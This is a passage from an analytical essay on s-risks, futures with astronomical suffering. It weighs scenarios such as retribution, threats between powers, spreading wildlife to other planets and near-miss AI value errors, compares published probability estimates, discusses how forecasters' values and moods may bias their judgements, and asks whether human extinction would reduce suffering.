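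Retribution may be a more likely motive than sadism for creating a hell-like future. Many people who hate cruelty still think that the wicked deserve to suffer, and some religions teach that they will suffer forever. A society with that belief and the technology to act on it could create such a future even if its leaders were not sadists.

A few sadists could also cause astronomical suffering without ruling everyone else. Lukas Gloor imagines a future in which everyone gets astronomical resources to use as they please. If sadists controlled a millionth of the 10³⁸ minds that Bostrom thought the Virgo Supercluster could support, they would have 10³² victims. This would be a terrible s-risk, but the future would not be hell-like if the other minds were happy.

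Conflict can cause suffering that neither side values for its own sake. An army besieging a town may threaten to torture the inhabitants unless the defenders surrender. The threat can work only if the defenders care about the inhabitants. If they refuse, the army may carry it out so that the next town believes its threats. A future power could likewise exploit a rival's compassion by threatening to create suffering minds. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, remarked in 2017 that the most likely reasons to create suffering come from the existence of civilisations that hate it.

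Threats can cause astronomical suffering only if there are powers able to threaten each other and their bargaining fails. In the discussion where Christiano made his remark, another participant argued that a single superintelligent system would probably come to dominate, leaving nobody to threaten. Kaj Sotala, who has written about s-risks with Gloor, replied that humans are superintelligent compared with chimpanzees but have still divided into many rival powers. Neither argument settles the matter, because the first assumes that one system will get far ahead of the rest and the second relies on a species whose members all have similar abilities.

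### Wild animals on other planets

Wild animals show how suffering can continue because nobody stops it. Most die young, and the survivors breed and repeat the cycle. If many planets already have animals like ours, a civilisation that found them and left them alone would be allowing suffering on an astronomical scale. Gloor thinks this scenario is unlikely because the observable universe appears to be empty.

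Humans might, however, spread wildlife to other planets. They could terraform a planet, altering it until Earth's plants and animals can live there, or send out capsules of microbes from which animals might eventually evolve. The Center on Long-Term Risk guide classes the spread of wildlife as an incidental s-risk because the colonists would cause it while pursuing something else. Once the animals were established, their suffering would continue even if the colonists did nothing more.

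Tomasik notes that there may be many more planets that could support life than planets that already have it, and that scattering capsules to spread life is easier than sending missions to help the animals afterwards. Some people would welcome spreading life. Tomasik quotes Marshall Savage, who called the failure to do so "a crime of unutterable magnitude" in a 1994 book on colonising the galaxy. But Tomasik thinks terraforming would probably take thousands of years, and he expects human-level digital intelligence within a few hundred. Digital minds would not need habitable planets, so colonists might have little use for them. Such minds could also use far more of a star's energy than life on planets does, so they might account for most future suffering or happiness even if people spread wildlife widely.

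Space agencies currently take some trouble to avoid spreading life from Earth. They sterilise Mars rovers, and they steered the Galileo and Cassini probes into Jupiter and Saturn at the end of their missions partly to avoid contaminating moons that might harbour life. But their aim is to protect alien life and scientific evidence, so they might not object to seeding a planet they knew to be lifeless.

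### Near misses

In a near miss, people try to build a system that promotes happiness and prevents suffering, and they almost succeed. In the simplest case, a program is designed to score every outcome and choose the one with the highest score, but someone mistakenly puts a minus sign in front of the score, so the program chooses the worst outcome.

A sceptic objected that narrowly missing chocolate ice cream gets you strawberry ice cream, not hot pepper extract. The reply was that almost identical designs can have opposite results, just as the route to a shop is almost the same as the route into its front wall. This is a good reply, but someone would probably notice a simple sign error the first time they tested the program. A mistaken concept is more dangerous because a system built on it may appear to work.

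Gloor's example is a system instructed to create as many happy minds as possible. If the system used a mistaken account of what makes a mind happy, it might create enormous numbers of minds in conditions that made some of them miserable. Its designers might also define suffering too narrowly. If their definition left out minds as simple as an insect's, the system could fill realistic simulations of nature with such minds and register no harm.

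Near misses could be worse than complete failures because a system with an arbitrary goal creates minds only when they are useful to that goal, whereas a system with nearly human values creates them as part of its goal. One participant in the 2017 discussion compared the possibilities to a flat plain with a tall peak surrounded by a very deep pit. The plain represents machines that kill everyone and do little else, the peak represents a machine with exactly the right values, and the pit represents machines whose values are slightly wrong.

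Gloor takes near misses seriously but thinks that most flawed attempts would contain no more suffering than a typical future under machines with alien goals. In his view, only a few kinds of error would make things much worse. Nobody has built a system of this kind, so there is no evidence about how many of the possible errors would do so.

### The case for a low probability

Almost nobody wants a hell-like future, while many people would work to bring about a very good one. Gloor therefore thinks the best futures are much more likely than the worst. A civilisation would create the best ones intentionally, but the worst would happen only if things went wrong in very specific ways. He thinks it reasonable to treat moderately good and moderately bad futures as similarly likely.

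Indifference weakens this argument, because factory farming became enormous without anyone wanting chickens to suffer. But indifference usually leads to a mixture of good and bad experiences. An uncaring machine economy might contain contented programs as well as suffering ones, and a tyrant who torments most of the population will presumably allow the rulers some pleasure. The controlling powers would produce a future with almost nothing good in it only if they aimed at misery or happened to need minds that feel little else.

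Wealth and technology have also removed many causes of suffering. Anaesthetics made surgery bearable, and vaccines eradicated smallpox. In a 2020 essay on disappointing futures, Michael Dickens expected poverty to keep shrinking and more humane ways of producing food to eventually replace factory farming. But wealth has so far increased the number of farmed animals. Dickens suggests the record is mixed because people tend to abandon an injustice when it stops being useful to them, so one that remains useful may continue indefinitely. Cheap meat grown from cells could end chicken farming, but if programs that suffer turned out to be the cheapest workers, technological progress would increase their number.

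Suffering on this scale also requires very many minds. Dickens points out that interstellar travel is extremely difficult and offers no obvious economic reward, so humans may never leave the solar system. There could still be many artificial minds on Earth if computers can feel. Caviola and Saad's respondents gave a median probability of 90% that digital minds are possible in principle, and put the chance that anyone will ever create them at 73%. Someone who doubts both that humans will settle other star systems and that computers can feel has good reason to consider most s-risks very unlikely.

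### Do many unlikely paths add up?

Althaus and Gloor reply that only one of these scenarios has to come true. They cite research by the psychologists Maya Bar-Hillel and Efrat Neter, who found that people sometimes judge "A or B" to be less likely than A alone, which is impossible. If there were 20 independent paths to astronomical suffering, each with a 1% chance, the chance of at least one would be

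1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

The calculation is correct, but the paths in the literature are not independent. Suppose all 20 require vast numbers of artificial minds that can feel, and such minds have a 5% chance of ever existing. Each path can still have a 1% chance, but the chance that at least one happens cannot exceed 5%, even if more such paths are added.

A long list is also weak evidence in itself, because anyone can lengthen it by dividing one story into several less likely ones. And a detailed story usually has several steps. If it has five, each with a 20% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole story is 0.2⁵, or 0.032%. Twenty such stories add up to only about 0.6%.

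The argument works better for s-risks in general than for hell-like futures. One large source of suffering is enough for an s-risk, but a hell-like future also requires nearly every source of happiness to fail. If ten sources each had an independent 50% chance of failing, the chance that all ten would fail would be less than one in a thousand. But a tyranny or a single dominant machine could destroy all of them at once, so estimates of the chance of a hell-like future should focus on such common causes instead of counting scenarios.

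If some programs suffer as a side effect of their work, others may enjoy theirs, and this unintended happiness can also add up. David Althaus argues that it does not offset the risk of suffering, because a very good future must avoid pain, boredom, injustice, loneliness and much else, while a single failure can ruin it. This is plausible if a good life needs many different things. But if pleasure is all that matters, a galaxy of simple contented programs would be very good even without justice or friendship.

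Althaus and Gloor have a stronger argument against extreme optimism. They report that some prominent effective altruists (people who try to use evidence to do the most good) privately expected the future to contain a million times as much happiness as suffering. Suppose a good future contains one unit of happiness and a hell-like future one unit of suffering. If the hell-like future has even a 1% chance, the expected ratio is 99 to 1. For the ratio to reach a million to one, that chance must be about one in a million, and it is hard to see how anyone could know enough about the distant future to be that confident. Althaus and Gloor do expect more happiness than suffering, plausibly quite a bit more, counting extreme happiness and extreme suffering equally. But they think most of that happiness comes from a few unlikely futures, so the median future is less likely to be good.

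### The numerical estimates

Few people have estimated how likely different futures are, and their estimates measure different things. In 2018 Gloor guessed that a nearly ideal future spread across space was about 40 times less likely than the whole range of space-faring futures with much less happiness. If these are the only two possibilities for a space-faring civilisation, the nearly ideal future has a chance of about 2.4%, and the other 97.6% covers everything from mediocre futures to terrible ones. Gloor thought that futures as bad as his "astronomical suffering" scenario, or worse, were very rare, because most futures with a lot of suffering would also contain some happiness. When a reader asked whether anyone had assigned probabilities to the different scenarios, he answered that he knew of no principled attempt.

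Christiano came closest to giving a probability for s-risks themselves. In the 2017 discussion, he guessed that they were about 100 times less likely than existential risks. Aird (2020) compiled a database in which estimates of total existential risk this century run from 1%, by the philosopher William MacAskill, to 50%, by the astronomer Martin Rees, who was estimating the chance that present civilisation will not survive. Dividing these by 100 gives an s-risk probability of 0.01% to 0.5%, and dividing Ord's one in six gives about 0.17%. If the hell-like future in the worked gamble has a 0.17% chance, preventing hell matters more than preventing extinction only for someone with an exchange rate above about 13. The threshold is about 6 at 0.5% and about 30 at 0.01%.

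Tomasik gives a 70% probability that settling space would cause more suffering than it reduces, and 30% that it would do the opposite. This estimate counts only total suffering and ignores happiness. A galaxy of blissful people with occasional headaches would count towards the 70%, because it would contain more suffering than Earth does now.

Tomasik also asked whether human-inspired colonisation of space would "cause net suffering", a phrase that he and the forecaster Pablo Stafforini interpreted differently. Tomasik meant that the amount of suffering would increase, and he gave this a 72% chance. Stafforini gave a 1% chance because he took the question to be whether there would be more suffering than happiness. Tomasik's own answer to that question was slightly below 50%, while Stafforini gave a 99% chance that the amount of suffering would increase. Stafforini later said that he no longer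 endorsed either of his figures.

Dickens answered 40% to the ambiguous question. In his 2020 essay, he gave a one in three chance that civilisation will last a long time but be bad on balance, or only slightly good. He also polled 12 members of an effective altruism group. On average, they gave a 39% chance that civilisation would survive and avoid dystopia but never reach its potential, and a 19% chance that it would reach its potential. The remaining 42% covers all existential catastrophes, but the poll didn't measure how much of this involved astronomical suffering.

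The table includes the survey by Caviola and Saad, who asked about the welfare of all digital minds ten years after the first one. Of the 67 participants, 52 answered the question, using a scale from 1 (strongly negative) through 4 (roughly neutral) to 7 (strongly positive).

| Who and when | What the estimate covers | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloor, 2018 | A nearly ideal space-faring future, compared with space-faring futures containing much less happiness | About 40 times less likely | Personal judgement |
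| Gloor, 2018 | Astronomical suffering with little or no happiness, or something worse | "Very rare", with no figure | Judgement that most bad futures contain some happiness |
| Christiano, 2017 | S-risks, compared with existential risks | About 100 times less likely | Guess in an online discussion |
| Tomasik, 2011, revised to 2019 | Settling space causes more suffering than it reduces | About 70% | Judgement after comparing mechanisms |
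| Tomasik, 2020 | Settling space creates more suffering than happiness | Slightly below 50% | Even odds for an unknown collection of minds, adjusted slightly |
| Stafforini, by 2017 | The same | 1%, later withdrawn | Personal judgement |
| Dickens, by 2017 | Settling space causes "net suffering" | 40% | Personal judgement |
| Dickens, 2020 | Civilisation lasts but is bad on balance or only slightly good | One in three | Rough personal judgement |
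| Dickens's poll, 2020 | Civilisation lasts and avoids dystopia but never reaches its potential | Mean 39%, median 40% | 12 volunteers |
| Effective altruists, reported in 2016 | Expected happiness compared with expected suffering | 1,000,000 to 1 | Private remarks |
| Caviola and Saad, 2025 | Welfare of digital minds ten years after the first | Median 5, mean 4.4; 20% of respondents expected it to be negative | Survey of 52 people |

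The last row means that about ten of the 52 respondents expected digital minds to be badly off on balance, not that a bad outcome has a 20% probability. Someone who answered 5 may still have thought there was a substantial chance of a disaster, and someone who answered 3 may have expected only mild discomfort.

The survey also excluded some of the minds that most worry s-risk researchers, such as simple subroutines, because participants considered only minds with at least roughly a human capacity for welfare. The question covered only ten years and assumed that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresented people who consider digital minds likely or important. Respondents who expected negative welfare mentioned mistreatment, monotonous work and suffering during training, while the optimists thought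 that designers would deliberately make digital minds happy or that the minds could modify themselves to avoid bad experiences.

### Why these are judgements, and what could change them

The people who gave these figures imagined possible futures and judged how plausible they seemed, and their values may have affected the result. None of the figures comes from counting cases or from a tested model. When Christiano gave some other estimates about AI, he called them "very made up" and said he would give different numbers if asked again. Agreement between forecasters is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they may have influenced one another. Aird warns that many of the people in his database had probably seen one another's estimates or talked at length, and the people who have estimated s-risks form an even smaller circle.

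Better forecasts of the number of artificial minds would help only a little. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) focuses on how many there may be, and notes that anyone interested in their welfare must also predict what they will be like. The number alone doesn't determine how much suffering there would be, because a trillion minds might feel nothing, and a thousand might each suffer far more intensely than a human.

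Evidence about which physical systems can feel would therefore be the most useful. If scientists had good reason to think that digital computers cannot, suffering subroutines, painful simulations and artificial torture victims would come off the list, leaving mainly biological beings. If they found that simple learning programs can feel pain, incidental s-risks would become much more likely, because such programs need so little computing power that enormous numbers of them can be run.

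The future of farming could test the claim that wealth removes suffering. If factory farming declines once alternatives cost the same, that would show that mild compassion is enough when it is free. A decline while alternatives still cost more would be more encouraging, because it would show that people are willing to pay to spare others pain. How companies and governments treat the first artificial minds with a credible claim to feel would be more direct evidence, because those minds could far outnumber farm animals.

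Researchers could also learn from less powerful AI systems whether attempts to teach them human values usually fail harmlessly or produce distorted versions of what people wanted. Frequent distortions would make near misses more likely. Concentration of power would matter too, since a lasting hell-like future probably requires someone or something in power that nobody else can remove. Researchers could use such evidence to judge whether the risk is rising or falling, but not whether the chance of a hell-like future is one in a hundred or one in ten thousand.

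## How values shape judgements of that likelihood

When the evidence is too weak to distinguish a chance of one in a hundred from one in ten thousand, a forecaster's values can easily influence the estimate. Logically, they should not, because becoming an antinatalist or an efilist teaches someone nothing about whether computers can feel or whether a tyrant will control advanced machines. Benatar's asymmetry implies that it is wrong to create even a life of eighty blissful years and a single pinprick, so an antinatalist can expect a wonderful future and still think it wrong to create the people who would live in it. Efilists do predict that suffering will continue for as long as there are beings that can feel, but this would be true even if there were very little suffering, so it gives no probability for suffering on an astronomical scale.

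In practice, values can affect estimates of this likelihood in four ways. They can change what a person counts as a hell-like future, how good they think lives are today, how small a probability they consider worth acting on, and which conclusion they hope to reach, though only the last is plainly a bias.

### One future, two descriptions

Knutsson points out that the words "risk" and "disaster" contain a value judgement, because people use them only for things they consider bad. He writes of "purported" risks when he doubts that the outcome would be bad.

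Suppose that humanity stays on Earth for ten thousand years, during which a trillion people live. Of these, 95% have 100 units of happiness and 20 of suffering, and the other 5% have 20 units of happiness and 60 of suffering. Two forecasters give this ordinary future a 60% chance. They also agree on a 1% chance that nearly everyone will live in torment, and a 39% chance that humanity will soon die out. (All the figures are invented.)

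| | Total utilitarian | Antinatalist who accepts Benatar's asymmetry |
|---|---|---|
| The 950 billion better lives | Worth +80 each | Each a harm to the person who lives it |
| The 50 billion worse lives | Worth −40 each | Each a greater harm |
| The ordinary future as a whole | Worth +74 trillion | A trillion harms, with no loss to anyone if it never happens |
| Chance of "a terrible future" | 1% | 61% |

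The last row looks like an enormous disagreement about the facts, but the forecasters agree about every event.

Benatar's asymmetry alone does not make the ordinary future hell-like, because it allows that pleasure is good for people who exist. That future comes closer to being hell-like if Benatar is also right that people badly overrate their lives. An efilist who thinks pleasure is only relief from craving can say that these lives contain nothing good, in which case they would be hell-like if their suffering is severe.

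The forecasts by Tomasik and Stafforini may be a real example. Stafforini was more confident than Tomasik that settling space would increase the amount of suffering, but he thought it far less likely that suffering would exceed happiness. The second judgement depends on how much weight suffering gets relative to happiness, and Tomasik gives priority to reducing suffering. They may also have expected different amounts of happiness, so their values may not explain the whole gap. A better question would describe an event that both could recognise, such as a trillion beings spending most of their lives in pain that they would give almost anything to stop.

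### Where a forecast starts

One natural way to forecast is to start with the present and ask how much it might change. Suppose two forecasters rate the average quality of life on a scale where 0 is neutral and −7 is torment. Both expect no change on average but allow for large changes in either direction, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3. They differ only in how they rate life today.

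| Outcome | Present average of +2 | Present average of −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average future life is below 0 | 25% | 63% |
| Average future life is below −7 | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Lowering the starting point by three points makes the worst outcomes about 17 times as likely. If people really do overrate their lives, the lower starting point is correct, so the gloomier forecast need not be biased.

However, the calculation treats torment as an extreme case of ordinary decline. A lasting tyranny or a machine with slightly wrong values would not arise that way, and its likelihood hardly depends on whether the average life today rates +2 or −1. So a low view of present lives is a good reason to expect an ordinary future to be bad, but only a weak reason to expect a hell-like one. The same applies to efilists, who start even lower because they count wild animals. This lower starting point matters only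 for futures in which wild animals, or beings with similar lives, are common.

People can also mistakenly count the same value twice. Someone with an exchange rate of 5 may rate today's lives as bad because they count suffering five times as much as happiness, then multiply the suffering by five again when calculating expected value, which in effect raises their exchange rate to 25.

### When "likely enough to matter" sounds like "likely"

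When a reader asked Lukas Gloor for the probabilities of various bad futures, he also said he imagined that disagreement about the probabilities was rarely what divided people in practice. He reasoned that a particularly suffering-focused person needs only a low probability to change what they do, while someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally needs quite a high one.

The worked gamble, a choice between preventing extinction and preventing hell, illustrates his point. A total utilitarian should prevent hell first if the chance of hell, given survival, is above about 3.5%. For someone with an exchange rate of 10, the threshold is about 0.26%. If both put the chance at 1%, only the second will make preventing hell the priority.

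People with different values can misunderstand each other when they call hell "likely enough to matter". The person with an exchange rate of 10 means that its chance is above 0.26%. The total utilitarian would use those words only for a chance above 3.5%, and may conclude that the other person is a pessimist. Someone who has spent years planning against a disaster could also easily confuse themselves, forgetting that they planned for it because of its size, not because it was likely.

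Gloor saw a similar danger in his map of possible futures. He warned readers not to call it "The likely future", since he had concentrated on what could go wrong and some of the scenarios might be highly improbable. A complete map would also need entries for things like happy subroutines. Yet the reader who asked about probabilities, and who was not particularly downside-focused, mostly treated all the outcomes on this map and on an imagined map of good futures as about equally likely. An estimate made this way depends on how the map-maker divides up the possibilities. With five bad outcomes and five good ones, the chance of a bad outcome is 50%. If the map-maker splits one bad outcome into four, the chance rises to 8 in 13, or 62%, without any new evidence.

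Optimists can cause the same confusion. Bostrom argues that even a tiny reduction in existential risk is enormously valuable, and someone who hears that preventing extinction should come before everything else may infer that extinction is likely.

### Suspicious convergence

People may also want a forecast to support what they already believe or do. Vinding (2021), in *Antinatalism and reducing suffering*, discusses a closely related problem, "suspicious convergence", a term he takes from a 2016 essay by Gregory Lewis. In Lewis's example, Oliver argues that giving money to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor says she cares mainly about human welfare, Oliver replies that giving to the opera is best for that too. The two aims are so different that it would be surprising if the same donation were best for both.

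Vinding thinks the same of the claim that urging people not to have children is the best way to reduce suffering for all sentient beings. Benatar counts the animals that suffer when people destroy their habitats, but he leaves out the animals that are never born because the habitat is gone. Vinding thinks antinatalist campaigning might even increase suffering, though he doesn't claim this shows that it would. There are also so many possible ways to reduce suffering in the long term that one simple message is unlikely to be the best. Vinding suggests that antinatalists might do more good by arguing for antinatalism about wild animals.

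The essay is about choosing actions, but the same suspicion can apply to estimates. Suppose an antinatalist believes that a hell-like future is likely, that extinction would reduce suffering, and that campaigning against births is the best way to help. None of these beliefs follows from antinatalism. If they were independent and each had an even chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be one in eight. An optimist should be just as suspicious if they believe that the future will be excellent, that preventing extinction is the best way to secure it, and that their own profession is the best place to do so.

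The three beliefs are related, because extinction is more likely to reduce suffering if the alternative is a hell-like future. People may also base their values on their forecasts. *Introduction and Validation of the Short Antinatalism Scale (S-ANS)* cites a 2020 study which found that optimism about future children reduced support for antinatalism. Convenient agreement among someone's beliefs is a reason to check each one separately, but it does not prove that any of them is biased.

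### Do people expect what they want?

Before the 1932 American presidential election, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, while 73% of Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. Krizan and Windschitl (2007) report in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* that surveys from American presidential races between 1950 and 1982 show the same pattern, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.68 between preferences and predictions. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.) This doesn't prove that wishes cause expectations, because voters may choose a candidate they expect to win, or something they know about a candidate may affect both their preference and their prediction.

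A desirability bias exists only if wanting an outcome makes a person think it more likely, so researchers have to vary how desirable the outcome is to test for it. The results of such experiments were mixed, and Krizan and Windschitl called the evidence "surprisingly thin". Most of the support came from experiments in which people predicted whether the card drawn from a deck would be one that won or lost them something. According to Windschitl, Smith and colleagues (2010), in *The desirability bias in predictions*, people in such experiments are often realistic about the odds but guess in the direction they prefer. If so, wishes may distort answers to "Will the future be terrible?" more than answers to "How likely is a terrible future?"

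People's predictions may be more biased when they want an outcome more. In *Hope Over Experience*, Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011) asked American football fans to predict the games in each of the 17 weeks of the 2008 season. They paid fans for accurate predictions and analysed 386 people who had answered in at least 14 weeks. These fans predicted that their favourite team would win 69% of the time, although those teams won only half their games. The bias remained after the researchers allowed for the bookmakers' forecasts, the quality of the teams and the fans' familiarity with them, and it was greater when fans wanted a win more. As the season went on, fans got better at predicting which games their team would win, but they were as over-optimistic after four months as after four weeks. According to *Not by desire alone*, later experiments, including some that assigned the desired outcome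 at random, have eased earlier doubts about whether the bias exists.

Krizan and Windschitl suggest that people let their wishes influence a prediction less when they know that someone can check it. Football fans find out every week whether they were right, but nobody alive today will see how the next billion years turn out, so people who forecast astronomical suffering lack this restraint.

These findings apply more directly to optimists than to antinatalists. Optimists want the future to be good, and many have further reasons to hope so, such as having children or working on the technologies that will shape it. The bias would make them underestimate the chance of a hell-like future. But antinatalists do not want such a future either, so the same bias should make them too hopeful. If they overestimate the danger, the cause is more likely to be motivated reasoning, or wanting to reach a particular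 conclusion. An antinatalist may dread a hell-like future and still welcome an argument that it is coming, because the argument seems to vindicate their view.

Group membership could strengthen that motive for either side. A member of an efilist forum who says that hell is unlikely may seem disloyal, and so may a member of a space society who says that settling other planets would probably be a disaster. People who disagree may also leave, which makes the group's opinion look more unanimous than it was. The football study cannot measure this pressure separately, because wanting their team to win was part of being a fan.

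### Personality, mood and antinatalist views

Psychologists have also asked who agrees with antinatalism. Schönegger (2021), in *What's up with anti-natalists?*, surveyed Americans online, asking them to rate four antinatalist arguments or statements, and analysed the answers of the 194 who could summarise one of them. They also completed questionnaires about depression and three personality traits: Machiavellianism (cynical manipulation), narcissism, and psychopathy (low empathy and disregard for ordinary morality). These measured tendencies in the general public and were not diagnoses. Two months later, 99 of the same people passed the checks in a follow-up. Meehan, Zeigler-Hill and Shackelford (2022), in *Dark personality traits and anti-natalist beliefs*, repeated the exercise with 448 other Americans and divided each trait into parts. The table gives correlations with agreement that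 it is better not to exist, and therefore wrong to have children.

| Trait | Schönegger, first survey | Schönegger, follow-up | Meehan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.41 for meanness, 0.41 for disinhibition, −0.06 for boldness |
| Machiavellianism | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.45 for antagonism, −0.20 for ambition and confidence, −0.37 for planning |
| Narcissism | 0.32 | −0.02 | 0.48 for antagonism, 0.11 for extraversion, −0.01 for neuroticism |

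In the first survey, total scores on the four statements had a correlation of 0.54 with symptoms of depression. They had no significant relationship with risk aversion, which is surprising given how many antinatalist arguments appeal to the risk of a terrible life. Agreement did not rise in the follow-up, conducted during the pandemic in spring 2020, although the people hit hardest by the pandemic may have been less likely to reply.

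These are correlations among members of the public, who on average disagreed with the statement in the table. Someone with contempt for humanity may agree, for reasons very different from Benatar's, that people should stop having children. Schönegger also concedes that the questionnaires may partly measure the same thing, a negative attitude to life.

*Introduction and Validation of the Short Antinatalism Scale (S-ANS)* criticises earlier studies, including Schönegger's, for using measures of antinatalism that nobody had tested for reliability. Among 297 people, higher scores on the new five-item scale went with slightly lower life satisfaction (a correlation of −0.20), very slightly lower emotional empathy (−0.08) and, more strongly, lower social conservatism (−0.43). On this evidence, social conservatism predicts antinatalist views better than life satisfaction or emotional empathy does.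 A separate sample of 99 self-described antinatalists scored far higher on the scale than the general public, but the researchers did not give them the questionnaires on empathy and life satisfaction.

Meehan and colleagues came closest to measuring a belief about the facts by asking how safe and how enticing people found the world. Those who saw it as safe agreed less with the statement in the table (−0.29), as did those who saw it as beautiful and fascinating (−0.35). This is consistent with the idea that a low view of the present goes with antinatalism, but it doesn't show which comes first. A person can also find the world dangerous and dull without expecting astronomical suffering in the future.

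### Why the origin of a belief does not refute it

Some people dismiss antinatalism as a symptom of depression. Epoché Magazine's *On Antinatalism and Depression* replies that a proponent's mental health doesn't affect whether the argument is true. It adds that the charge might even help antinatalists, because some psychologists think depressed people see the world more accurately, a hypothesis called depressive realism.

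The evidence for that hypothesis is weak. Moore and Fresco (2012), in *Depressive realism*, combined 75 studies with 7,305 participants. The effect was 0.15 standard deviations in studies without an objective standard of reality, but only 0.03 in studies with one. Schönegger notes that many such studies tested whether people could tell how much pressing a button controlled a light, which has little to do with whether life is worth starting.

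Gerald Harrison uses a similar argument against the other side, saying that biology explains the belief that having children is permissible more easily than it explains antinatalism. Evolution would favour a liking for children whether or not creating them is wrong, but people can also have good reasons for a belief that evolution has given them, as they do for believing that cliffs are dangerous.

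When a belief has a suspicious origin, the fact that someone holds it is weaker evidence that it is true. Suppose a forecaster would call astronomical suffering likely nine times out of ten if the risk were high, and eight times out of ten if it were low. If you began by thinking high and low risk equally probable, hearing the forecaster call it likely should raise your confidence that the risk is high only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. The forecaster may still be right, but their opinion is very weak evidence.

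The influence of values and mood matters more for estimates of hell-like futures than for Benatar's asymmetry, because anyone can check the steps of his argument without knowing his mood. Most of the published probabilities are personal judgements with few steps to check, so their value depends heavily on whether the person giving them would have answered differently in a safer or more dangerous world. The same applies to optimists' estimates. If an effective altruist expects a million times as much happiness as suffering, a listener should ask what evidence could have lowered the figure.

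### A survey that could separate the explanations

Neither Schönegger nor Meehan and colleagues asked participants how likely a hell-like future is, so their results cannot show whether antinatalists give higher estimates. A suitable survey would measure each person's values, forecasts, mood and opinion of life today. It would ask about the future first in moral terms and then in terms of events, such as how many beings will be in constant pain. It would also ask what probability would justify action, and include some questions whose answers would be known within a year. The table shows how each explanation would appear in the results.

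| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| People count different futures as terrible | Antinatalists give higher estimates for "a terrible future" but not for the events |
| People start from different views of life today | The difference shrinks when researchers compare people who rate present lives equally |
| People need different probabilities to act | Groups give similar percentages, but antinatalists more often call the risk "serious" |
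| People want different conclusions to be true | A difference remains, and is larger for questions that nobody can check |

Researchers would need about 200 people to reliably detect a correlation of 0.2, and nearly 800 to detect one of 0.1. They would also have to recruit committed antinatalists and efilists, who are rare. The scale's developers recruited 351 people through an antinatalist forum but had to exclude 252, many because they might have been bots, had failed an attention check or were not antinatalists.

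A single survey could not show whether people's values affect their estimates of the probability of astronomical suffering, or the reverse. To test this, researchers could give some participants an argument for antinatalism that says nothing about the future, and see whether their estimates rise. They could give others a forecast with no moral argument, and see whether their values change. Researchers should test optimistic arguments and forecasts in the same way.

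### Ideas that change the odds

Values can also affect the actual likelihood of a hell-like future, because people act on them. Knutsson discusses a list of "risks from philosophy" that the philosopher John Leslie published in 1996. Leslie was concerned with extinction, and one of his examples was the idea that justice requires carrying out a threat of revenge. Knutsson thinks that ideas favourable to revenge probably also raise the risk of astronomical suffering.

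He suggests three other candidates: the belief that adding happy lives is important even at the cost of more extreme suffering, a willingness to take risks of great harm, and the idea that humanity has a cosmic purpose to settle the universe. Such ideas could be dangerous because they encourage people to create vast numbers of new beings. If the number of beings stayed fixed, severe misery would be much more limited.

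Leslie's list also included negative utilitarianism and Schopenhauer's pessimism. Knutsson does not think these are important causes of s-risks, if they are causes at all. The causes he suggests are mostly the ambitions of people who want to fill space with happy beings. One would expect a suffering-focused philosopher to suggest these, so his list deserves the same scrutiny as any forecast that suits the forecaster's views.

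Extinctionist ideas could also raise the risk, because a humanity powerful enough to end suffering on other planets could also spread it there. Being willing to risk great harm is no less dangerous when the goal is a universe without sentient life. Total utilitarianism can also lower the risk, since its followers have a strong reason to prevent any future with more suffering than happiness.

Knutsson adds that an idea that raises one risk may still do more good than harm, and that nobody should conclude it ought to be silenced. An idea's danger also does not make it false. If belief in a cosmic purpose doubled the likelihood of hell-like futures, that would be a reason to watch what its believers build, but it would not show whether the universe has a purpose.

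## Whether human extinction would reduce suffering

Even someone who thinks that only suffering matters has to ask whether human extinction would reduce it. The simplest argument that it would is that humans are the only known beings who might settle other planets or build vast numbers of artificial minds. If they died out, they could not spread suffering beyond Earth. Space could hold far more beings than Earth, so preventing that spread would matter more than anything that happened on Earth afterwards.

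Lukas Gloor also argues that if humanity survives, people might create astronomical suffering but would probably find little existing suffering to relieve, because the universe appears empty. People with suffering-focused values therefore seem to have more to lose than to gain from space settlement.

The argument assumes that the universe would stay empty without humans. But wild animals would probably survive, and another species on Earth might evolve that could settle space. Civilisations from elsewhere might arrive, and if machines had killed humanity, they might settle space themselves.

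### Wild animals on an Earth without people

Human extinction would end human suffering and factory farming, but wild animals are far more numerous than people or livestock. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018), Brauner and Grosse-Holz use Tomasik's estimates that for every human there are about 10,000 wild vertebrates and between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders. A pandemic that killed every human would leave nearly all of these animals alive.

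Considering Earth alone, human extinction could increase suffering because it might lead to more wild animals. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that people have so far affected wild animals mainly by reducing their numbers through habitat destruction. If people vanished, forests and grasslands could spread over farms and cities, and Earth might support animals for another 500 million years.

Survivors might also help wild animals deliberately. David Pearce, who wants to abolish suffering through gene editing, argues that only humans or their successors could do this for the rest of the living world. Anthony DiGiovanni, who published a reply to Brauner and Grosse-Holz in 2021 and defends suffering-focused values, considers this one of the best reasons for people with those values to want humanity to survive. But he doubts that people would do it even if it became easy. He expects resistance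 from conservationists and from governments that want forests to absorb carbon, and he notes that forests are already growing back in some rich countries.

He also compares what humans might relieve on Earth with what they might spread. Suppose there is only a one-in-a-million chance that surviving humans will spread wildlife, or simulations of it, on the scale of a million Earths. The expected addition is

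0.000001 × 1,000,000 = 1

On DiGiovanni's figures, the wild animal suffering that humans could be expected to create on other planets equals all that exists on Earth, so humans would have to abolish all such suffering on Earth to break even. DiGiovanni considers these figures conservative, but the result depends entirely on them. If the chance of humans spreading wild animal suffering were a hundred times lower, at one in a hundred million, they would need to relieve only 1% of the suffering on Earth. There is evidence about the number of wild animals and the loss of their habitats, though nobody knows how much an insect can feel. Any estimate of how people will help or harm animals on other planets is a guess.

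DiGiovanni adds that human extinction need not mean leaving nature alone, because people might first build machines that cannot feel and leave them to reduce wild animal suffering after humans are gone. He concedes that humanity might have to survive for quite a long time to build them.

### Other species and other civilisations

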